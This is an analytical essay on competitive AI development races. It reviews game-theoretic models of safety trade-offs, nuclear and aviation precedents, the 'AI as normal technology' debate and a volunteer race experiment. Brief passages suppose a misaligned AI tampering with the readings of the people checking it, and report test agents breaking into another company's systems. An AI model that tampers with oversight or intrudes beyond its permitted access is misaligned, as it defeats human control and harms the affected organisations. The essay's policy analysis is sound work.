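In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so all of them choose the same s. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Its loss is the extra risk ε in the cases it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

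se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and µ reflects how much they can differ in capability. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, that is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears. A larger µ also reduces the risk, because a team gains little by skimping on precautions when teams differ a lot in capability.

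More information generally raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give zero risk if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent, because a team that finds out it is weak has a reason to take risks. If both teams' capabilities are public, the risk is 42 percent. The leading team then bases its safety level on its lead over the other team, so a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster.

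There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

All of this happens in a single round, so no team can respond to a rival cutting corners or offer to be careful if the others are too.

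### Would rational rivals race to their deaths?

One objection is that sensible people don't knowingly join a race that may kill them. The companies in the opening example do, partly because of how they value the outcomes. They value winning 80 points above losing, but losing only 20 points above disaster, and few people would rate coming second in business so close to dying.

Suppose a disaster is worth −400 instead of 0, and the risks are the same as in the original example. If the rival is careful, a company gets 50.8 by being careful and 42.8 by going fast. If the rival goes fast, the company gets −14.8 by being careful and −32 by going fast. Being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so there is no race.

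Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, make this argument about two states that must each either race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control costs both states C. A state's expected value is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C],

where s is its own level of safety and t is its rival's. Safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys of researchers.

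Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), where a state that races beats one that pauses 82 percent of the time. The formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race. Each state prefers the pause but has to trust the other to keep to it.
- If C is above 8.9, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

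Since a safe loss is worth 0 here, C is how much worse losing control is than a safe loss, divided by how much better victory is than a safe loss. In the opening example, C was 20/80, or 0.25, well inside the range where both states race. The thresholds also depend on how much a state gains by racing. If a racer beats a pauser only 68 percent of the time, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

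The results are less encouraging when one state is well ahead, because the other can still create danger by racing alone. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only real chance of winning.

Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the cost of catastrophe. Let V be the value of the prize, p the probability that the deployed system is safe, D the cost of ruin to each side, I the cost of deploying and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The two sides can then expect

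leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − p)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)p], however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V is greater than [I + (1 − p)D]/[(1 − S)p].

Suppose p = 0.5, I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0. Players deploy once the prize is worth 20, although deploying is a losing bet until the prize is worth 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, players still deploy at 20, but deploying is a losing bet until the prize is worth 1,020. Nuclear deterrence is different because, in Tan's comparison, a state that does not strike survives. The harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking, so greater harm makes states more cautious.

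The problem gets worse when each side believes it is the safer developer. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, though at least one of them must be wrong. With the same costs, each has reason to deploy first just to stop the other from doing so, even if the prize is worth nothing.

Tan's remedies change what the players stand to gain or lose. If a treaty guaranteed the loser about 45 percent of the prize, neither side in this example would deploy until V reached 220, the point at which deployment is worthwhile when both sides' losses are counted. Regulators could also make developers post collateral before deployment, since nobody could collect payment after an extinction.

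A large enough catastrophe stops the race for Roussel and colleagues but makes no difference for Tan, because the size of the disaster cancels out of a company's decision only if holding back does nothing to reduce the risk. In the opening example with disaster at −400, suppose instead that one fast company is enough to create the full 20 percent risk. A company facing a fast rival then gets −57.6 by being careful and −32 by going fast. It will race, and making the disaster worse won't change that, because it lowers both numbers equally. But if its rival is careful, the company gets 50.8 by being careful and −6.4 by going fast, so mutual care is stable too.

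Tan's players never reach that second outcome because the model begins with a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to go ahead. As Tan notes, Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead examine the choice before a race begins in a RAND study, and find that restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan's argument is persuasive about a government that is sure its rival will deploy next month whatever it does, but it doesn't show that rivals with time to influence each other would be in that position.

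The objection is therefore right that fear of death can stop a race, but this works only if the players value survival highly, judge the danger correctly and expect restraint from their rivals. Companies may also have less to lose than people do, because human extinction is no worse than bankruptcy for a company that cares only about its profits. Its executives presumably want to survive, but they may believe that the risk is small.

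### When rivals can watch and respond

A real race would last for months or years, and developers could change speed along the way. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk at each moment stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a proportional rate α as its own capability increases, and shrink at a smaller proportional rate β as its rival's capability increases.

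The result depends on the "effective hazard", h, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is for both firms to race forever, starting level with safety:

- Low risk, h < (1 − g)(α − β): racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Middle risk, between the two limits: racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- High risk, h > (1 − g)α: pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below this limit, the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more by racing even after allowing for the chance of disaster. An agreement between them wouldn't slow them down. The public might still want them to slow down, because in this model a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster.

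The upper limit matters to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm slows down, it gives up the whole benefit of its own extra capability, and its rival doesn't slow in return. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But in one example, a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up. This 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

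Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the leader is already far above the level that safety has reached, waiting would mean a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so the leader may keep racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead it to pace.

Firms may be able to hide their most capable systems from rivals. If g is ½ and a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only after six months, the firm can secretly go at full speed for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it keeps even if the rival then starts to race. In the middle region, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough and, technically, if the hazard can never rise above the upper limit. Pacing is possible at high risk and impossible at low risk, whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside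 evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom information was mostly dangerous, but the results differ because the players can respond to information in different ways. In a single round, a team that learns it is just behind can only decide how much safety to give up. In a longer contest, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, which gives the rival a reason not to speed up first. Tan describes both effects when discussing monitoring. Reliable evidence that a rival is years away lets the leader take its time, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

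So whether openness makes a race safer depends on the circumstances. It is most likely to help if it comes early and developers can respond to what they learn. Publishing a ranking of companies just before the race ends, with no agreement in place between them, would be closer to the situation Armstrong and colleagues warn about.

Trust matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that can't restart once they have stopped, and assume that the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they stop no later than the point where

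proportional gain in profit from one more step = hazard of that step,

calculated as if the rival stood still. Beyond this point, even a firm with no active competitor would want to stop. Whichever firm stops first therefore knows that the other will follow. They may still have gone further than a monopolist would have done.

When firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain eventually. Firms can accept this because they discount distant profits, and because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind without ending the danger.

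Doubts about the other firm can have the same effect. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are perfectly rational. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race to disaster. In this case, faster detection can at first make things worse, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This is a serious problem for the objection from self-interest, because rivals must be rational and also fairly confident that the others are.

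### How much speed does competition add?

The models so far show when rivals would race, but not how much faster they would go. Gan tries to estimate the increase in speed for three AI companies during the takeoff period. A company that delays by a month gives safety researchers more time, which usually makes later systems less dangerous. But its profits arrive a month later, and it is less likely to win the commercial prize.

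Let N be the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on a company's odds of winning and π the prize's share of everything at stake. A month of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π for a racing company,

r under a common rule.

The N in the first term comes from the hazard externality. When one of three companies slows down, it gets only a third of the benefit, because the other two are also less likely to lose everything. The delay must therefore reduce the hazard three times as much to be worthwhile. The second term comes from the contest. A head start helps one company win the prize at another's expense, so the three together gain nothing from it. With Gan's numbers, discounting adds 0.25 percentage points to the required reduction, the externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. A month's delay is worthwhile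 to a racing company only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
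| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 4.1 percent only if every company also raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. Without that increase, the race adds about 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

The 75 percent and the 18 months are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not findings of the model. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, and works out how strong the competition must be for that to happen. The model does produce the numbers for the common rule, but they depend on another AI Futures Project judgement, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. In the model, if extra time didn't produce safety knowledge, companies wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or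 following a common rule.

The 69 months also depend on the model's assumption that the companies' total computing power keeps doubling every six months. Under the common rule, they use only 0.06 percent of that power for research, but they still reach the end because the total grows nearly 3,000-fold. Investors probably wouldn't keep paying for that growth while AI improved so slowly. The 12-month limit may be a better guide to what a realistic rule could do, and it still leaves a 47 percent risk.

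It is hard to separate the danger caused by the contest from the danger caused by the externality, since each strengthens the other. In Gan's model, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done before removing the externality, but only 39 percent if it is done after.

Restraint by one company lowers the risk much less than a rule for all of them. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all the companies instead published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real companies would probably publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

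Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so each company would gain as much from going faster as it did before. In the model, if the audits led every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent.

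That is far above the 4.1 percent for the same safety spending under a common rule, but it is still a reduction of more than 21 percentage points, slightly better than having one company almost give up research. An agreement can therefore make a race less dangerous without slowing it. The Accord's audits might not increase safety spending that much, though, and Gan's model doesn't cover how well they would work.

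### What no race model can show

Each of these models requires an assumption about how dangerous the technology is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Tan assumes nearly the same about a system deployed without any safety research. Roussel and colleagues put the risk at 15 percent for a state that races and wins. When Gan lowers the assumed risk from 75 percent to 25 percent, the figure under the common rule is 3.8 percent and the race's contribution falls from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan's model can't reproduce the assumed speed of the race if the assumed risk is below about 12 percent.

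Fudenberg and Koh don't commit to a value for the hazard, but their limits show why the players' beliefs about it matter so much. Suppose the real hazard is 2, twice the upper limit in the earlier example, but both firms think it is 0.4. They will race, though they would refuse if they knew the real hazard. In most of these models, rational players know how large the danger is, but real developers disagree about it, and those who think it is small have the most reason to go fast.

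"Disaster" in the models also need not mean human extinction. In *Racing to Ruin*, it mainly means the extinction of the AI industry, after which no firm earns anything. The mathematics would be the same whether everyone died or governments permanently shut down every AI company after an accident.

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows that the strength of a race is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose an AI built without any precautions had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Two hostile teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, would then drop every precaution, because precautions would do them more harm than good. Doing so would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of disaster.

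## The record of earlier arms races and technologies

Models of a race rely on assumptions about how dangerous the technology is and how sensibly the rivals behave. For past technologies, there is at least a partial record of both. The nuclear arms race is the usual comparison because it came close to catastrophes that neither side wanted.

### Three nuclear near-accidents

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it, each more than 200 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety supervisor who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation.

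On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the radar stations and warning satellites, found no sign of missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

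On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a first strike to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as the glare of rocket engines.

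It is hard to say how close any of these came to disaster. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, for example, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But both false alarms ended well because somebody had an independent way to check the machine and a few minutes to use it. They had only minutes because each side kept missiles ready to fire before the other side's could land. Both governments accepted a standing risk of accidental war because they feared being caught unprepared, which is good evidence for step 2.

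The Soviet "dead hand", officially called Perimeter, entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described it roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for flashes, shocks and radiation from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect explosions and the links to the military command have gone dead, the system gives launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
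4. If those officers decide to go ahead, they fire rockets that fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. Perimeter may have made war less likely, because leaders who received a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. So some automation gives leaders more time to decide, and rivals may automate a dangerous decision without removing people entirely, although the officers in the bunker would have had nobody to consult and very little to check.

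### Rivals who weren't really ahead

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because refugee physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, and German scientists never got a reactor to work. An Allied intelligence mission found evidence of this in late 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, though it was still at war with Japan.

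In the late 1950s, American politicians and officials feared a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programme. Satellite photographs and other intelligence showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful ready for use. The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had more than a thousand. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares the missile gap with American fears about Chinese AI, and argues that just believing there is a race could push companies and governments to neglect safety.

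In both cases, the mistake about the rival helped start the build-up, but correcting it didn't stop the build-up. By then each programme had money, staff and new reasons to continue. Better information about a rival is therefore likely to help most before the spending begins.

Rivals can also misjudge how much winning a race is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses electricity as an example. Thomas Edison got rich from it, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. According to an article in Lawfare, weapons also spread quickly to any country able to build them, and AI should spread even faster because it is easy to copy. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. However, the Astral Codex Ten argument is explicitly limited to AI that is no more important than electricity or cars. If AI systems could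 greatly speed up their own improvement, a lead of even a few months might be worth much more than it was in 1945.

### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to figure out how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

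Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had made unrealistic assumptions. Suppose a region of air has been heated to temperature T. Let G(T) be the rate at which fusion releases energy there, and L(T) the rate at which the region loses energy as radiation. The burning can sustain itself only if

G(T) > L(T)

at some temperature the bomb can produce. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately used high estimates of fusion, and found that the losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature. Even so, they recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

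This is the best precedent for developers who assess an extinction risk in the middle of a race, and in some ways it is encouraging. The physicists took the danger seriously, calculated the risk and, if Compton's account is right, were prepared to stop. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set the limit on acceptable risk at about three in a million, although Bethe denied that the physicists had ever thought in terms of such a probability. The 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing state is 50,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

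The people who checked whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere were also the people building it, in secret, so no outsider could look for mistakes. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo did make a mistake. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The chance of such an error can matter more than the calculated risk. If a calculation shows no danger, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and a bad error would mean a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, the risk is 1 in 100,000.

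AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists, who knew what ignition would require and could measure or bound most of the quantities involved. Nobody has an equivalent of G and L for working out whether a superintelligent system would stay under control. A developer as conscientious as Compton might therefore be willing to stop if the risk exceeded three in a million and still have no good way to find out whether it did.

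### Does commercial competition make products less safe?

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites long-standing research in which competition, combined with harm that falls on others, leads people to take greater risks. It adds that researchers have paid too little attention to when this effect is strong and when weak. Aviation provides good examples of both.

In late 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a major customer, ordered hundreds of jets from Airbus, and Boeing soon decided to put larger engines on its old 737 instead. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also wanted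 to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if it proved necessary.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. The rest of the fleet kept flying, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A US House committee investigated and blamed, among other things, pressure to compete with Airbus and a regulator that had delegated too much of its work to Boeing.

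But over the longer term, flying has become far safer while airlines and manufacturers competed fiercely. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates that airline passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, an almost 40-fold drop in risk. The United States increased competition in 1978 when it stopped controlling fares and routes, but it kept regulating safety, and the accident rate continued to fall.

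Will Hunt's 2020 report on AI in aviation, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with people across the industry. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, Hunt found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a "long, slow" race to the top. Gupta (2020) says the report recommends trying AI first on tasks such as predicting maintenance needs, and developing standards there before using it in flight controls.

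Plane crashes are conspicuous, investigators usually find the cause, and passengers, courts and regulators can punish those responsible. Where these conditions hold, a company bears much of the harm it causes, so the hazard externality is small. Boeing lost around $20 billion over the 737 MAX, though only after two crashes. Aviation shows that competition is compatible with excellent safety, but the industry became safe by investigating failures and correcting later aircraft, which works only when most of humanity survives the failures.

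### When rivals held back

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Also in 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where others could detect a test fairly easily. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1987 the Americans and Soviets signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors into their bases to confirm it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

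The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The United States did give up its biological weapons, but it had begun to do so in 1969, partly because it considered them of little military use. The Harvard International Review is therefore too generous when it also counts the ban as a great success that defused an arms race.

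So restraint lasted best where each side could see what the other was doing, or where the weapon was of little use. AI capability is hard to observe, and the expected gains are enormous. Enforcement was also difficult. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, says that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that the effort worked as well as it did only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are public and rival states can catch up within months.

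AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* suggests that computing power is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Controlling computing power is more promising as a way to limit the speed of AI development than as a way to ban possession of AI. A state that wanted to keep AI from spreading would have to stop everyone who had the methods and enough chips. An agreement to limit speed could start with the few leading developers, who need huge and conspicuous data centres. But inspectors who counted chips wouldn't learn what the software could do, and a developer with better methods could move faster on the same hardware.

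### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades while people and organisations stay in control, without needing drastic policies or a technical breakthrough to do so. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They describe all this as their median expectation and don't give probabilities.

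The prediction of slow change depends on separating three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion bring the products into use, which requires organisations to change how they operate and takes longest when mistakes are dangerous. Prospect magazine's account of the argument gives the example of hospital software for predicting sepsis, which often fails in practice. Self-driving cars have also taken longer than their developers expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads.

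In reply to the race argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to the bottom happen in particular sectors and that each sector's regulators can deal with them. Shin (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises the contrast they draw between sectors. In aviation and self-driving cars, it is usually clear who caused an accident and who is liable, so the market can reward safety. The market doesn't do this for social media, where cause and liability are unclear. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect market forces to provide "an adequate incentive" against accidents in many cases, with regulation as a supplement. They also think AI accidents should be compared with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but didn't race to build reactors carelessly, because the harm was local and the public reacted strongly. They observe that the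 United States and China have mostly competed to develop models, without a matching rush to adopt them haphazardly.

The essay deliberately leaves out military AI, which is an obvious gap. Shin reports that a discussion group of machine-learning practitioners found this troubling. Armed forces are secretive, outsiders have little oversight of them, and an arms race in autonomous weapons could erode human control without any superintelligence. Another difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that a rule requiring a person to approve every decision would usually lead to rubber-stamping or make companies lose out to less safe competitors. They therefore rely on other controls, such as audits and automatic cut-offs. These may well work, but their account still means that competition pushes companies away from the strictest form of human control, as Critch's story about automated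 companies also supposes.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow effects would not show AI to be a normal technology, because it could spread gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. That much is correct. The speed at which hospitals adopt a system reflects how fast hospitals change, and is very weak evidence of what the system will be able to do in ten years.

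### Do the events of 2026 fit?

The economic evidence mostly fits the view that AI is a normal technology. Derek Thompson, a journalist who criticises its proponents' views on safety, grants that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment is rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes the adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

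Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI. AI systems can acquire abilities that surprise their developers, and Thompson thinks this justifies unusually strong government action. In their May 2026 response, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a hospital or a bank before doing harm. They rely instead on making society more resilient, so that defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

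The same point applies to loss of control, though they concede this less readily. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No business had to adopt a product for that to happen. If the most capable systems can do serious harm from inside the company developing them, the slow stages of innovation and adoption come too late to limit that harm.

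Governments haven't done much to slow the race either. Parekh (2026), relaying a September *New York Times* report, describes governments that were mostly debating, drafting and waiting while OpenAI paused training for the second time since July. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that America has successfully regulated powerful technologies from railroads to nuclear energy, and that existing laws on negligence and defective products already apply to AI companies. Khan is probably right that the tools exist, but institutions will keep people in control only if someone uses those tools in time.

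A defender of the normal-technology view could say that 2026 looked like an ordinary safety cycle, in which something failed, people noticed, and companies paused and tightened their controls. That description is fair so far, and it would fit even better if binding rules followed.

In July 2026 Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. The following month, Narayanan and Kapoor published evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, as they note in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays. But in November Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reported that the evaluation organisation METR had found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work.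 This is a second-hand report in an opinion piece, and a faster pace isn't necessarily a discontinuity. Still, Narayanan's exception covers the case that worries people most about a race, so someone could accept the framework for banks, hospitals and airlines and still fear what happens in a laboratory that automates its own research.

### How far the comparison goes

The nuclear record is less reassuring for AI than it looks, for two reasons. First, a bomb does nothing to stop its crew from disarming it. The warning systems that gave false alarms in 1979 and 1983 weren't working against the officers who checked them, and independent sensors gave accurate readings. A misaligned AI system that understood its situation might tamper with the readings. Second, nuclear weapons mainly threaten the people they are used against, whereas a state that wins a race to superintelligence might be the first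 to lose control of it.

Other differences suggest that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are built to destroy things, and two hostile alliances kept thousands of them ready to fire. AI is a general-purpose product whose makers want paying customers, and most of its possible failures would be small, visible and fixable.

Humanity's survival of every past race is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Until 1945 no arms race involved a weapon that could conceivably have killed everyone, so there are very few relevant cases. There is also a selection effect, because people can only look back on a history in which somebody survived. An extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year since 1945 would have given humanity a 92 percent chance of surviving 80 years, while a risk of 2 percent a year would have given it a 20 percent chance. Normally, survival would therefore favour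 the lower figure by more than four to one. Philosophers disagree about whether it does so here, because nobody could have observed the alternative.

The selection effect matters less for nuclear war, since most experts think that some people would survive one. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore evidence that deterrence, luck and careful officers can prevent one for a long time, but not that the risk is negligible. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 63 percent. Rendall and colleagues argue that the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will succeed forever, and they worry that early success in aligning AI could lead to the same complacency.

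## Experiments with people and with AI systems

Researchers have run small artificial races with people and with AI systems, because they can rerun these with one condition changed, which is impossible with the nuclear arms race. Some of the experiments on AI systems are relevant to step 2 as well as step 3, because developers and governments may let such systems make decisions.

### Two people, two imaginary companies

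In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up volunteers online. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round, without knowing what the other would choose. The rules were as follows:

- A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step, and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.
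- Unsafe choices also paid more in each round. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe choice earned 2.4 points and a Safe one earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, the figures were 2 and 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.
- Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were level, they split the prize.
- The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds.

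The chance of a setback was

m × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played),

where m was the maximum risk. It was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how that player would behave in the race. But players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. Domingos and Han later added a 10 percent group, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

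The rules of the game partly explain why a 90 percent risk didn't put people off. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and both players always choose Safe. They tie, and each gets 59 points. A player who had chosen Unsafe just once would have finished half a step ahead and collected 110.4 points, with a 10 percent chance of losing them, which averages out to about 99 points. So even in the most dangerous version of the game, taking a small risk against a careful rival earned more points on average than taking none. This doesn't explain why players took the risk more than half the time.

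After the predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would then have had a chance of about 70 percent.

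The pattern in the study's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the round before. The strength of this result also depended on the details of the analysis: a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 5 percent of the time in one version and 11 percent in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead took more risk instead.

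Even the evidence for a response to rivals is weak. Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a link less than half as strong, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers who search through data after their predictions fail are also more likely to find patterns by luck, so somebody should repeat the experiment with these patterns as the predictions.

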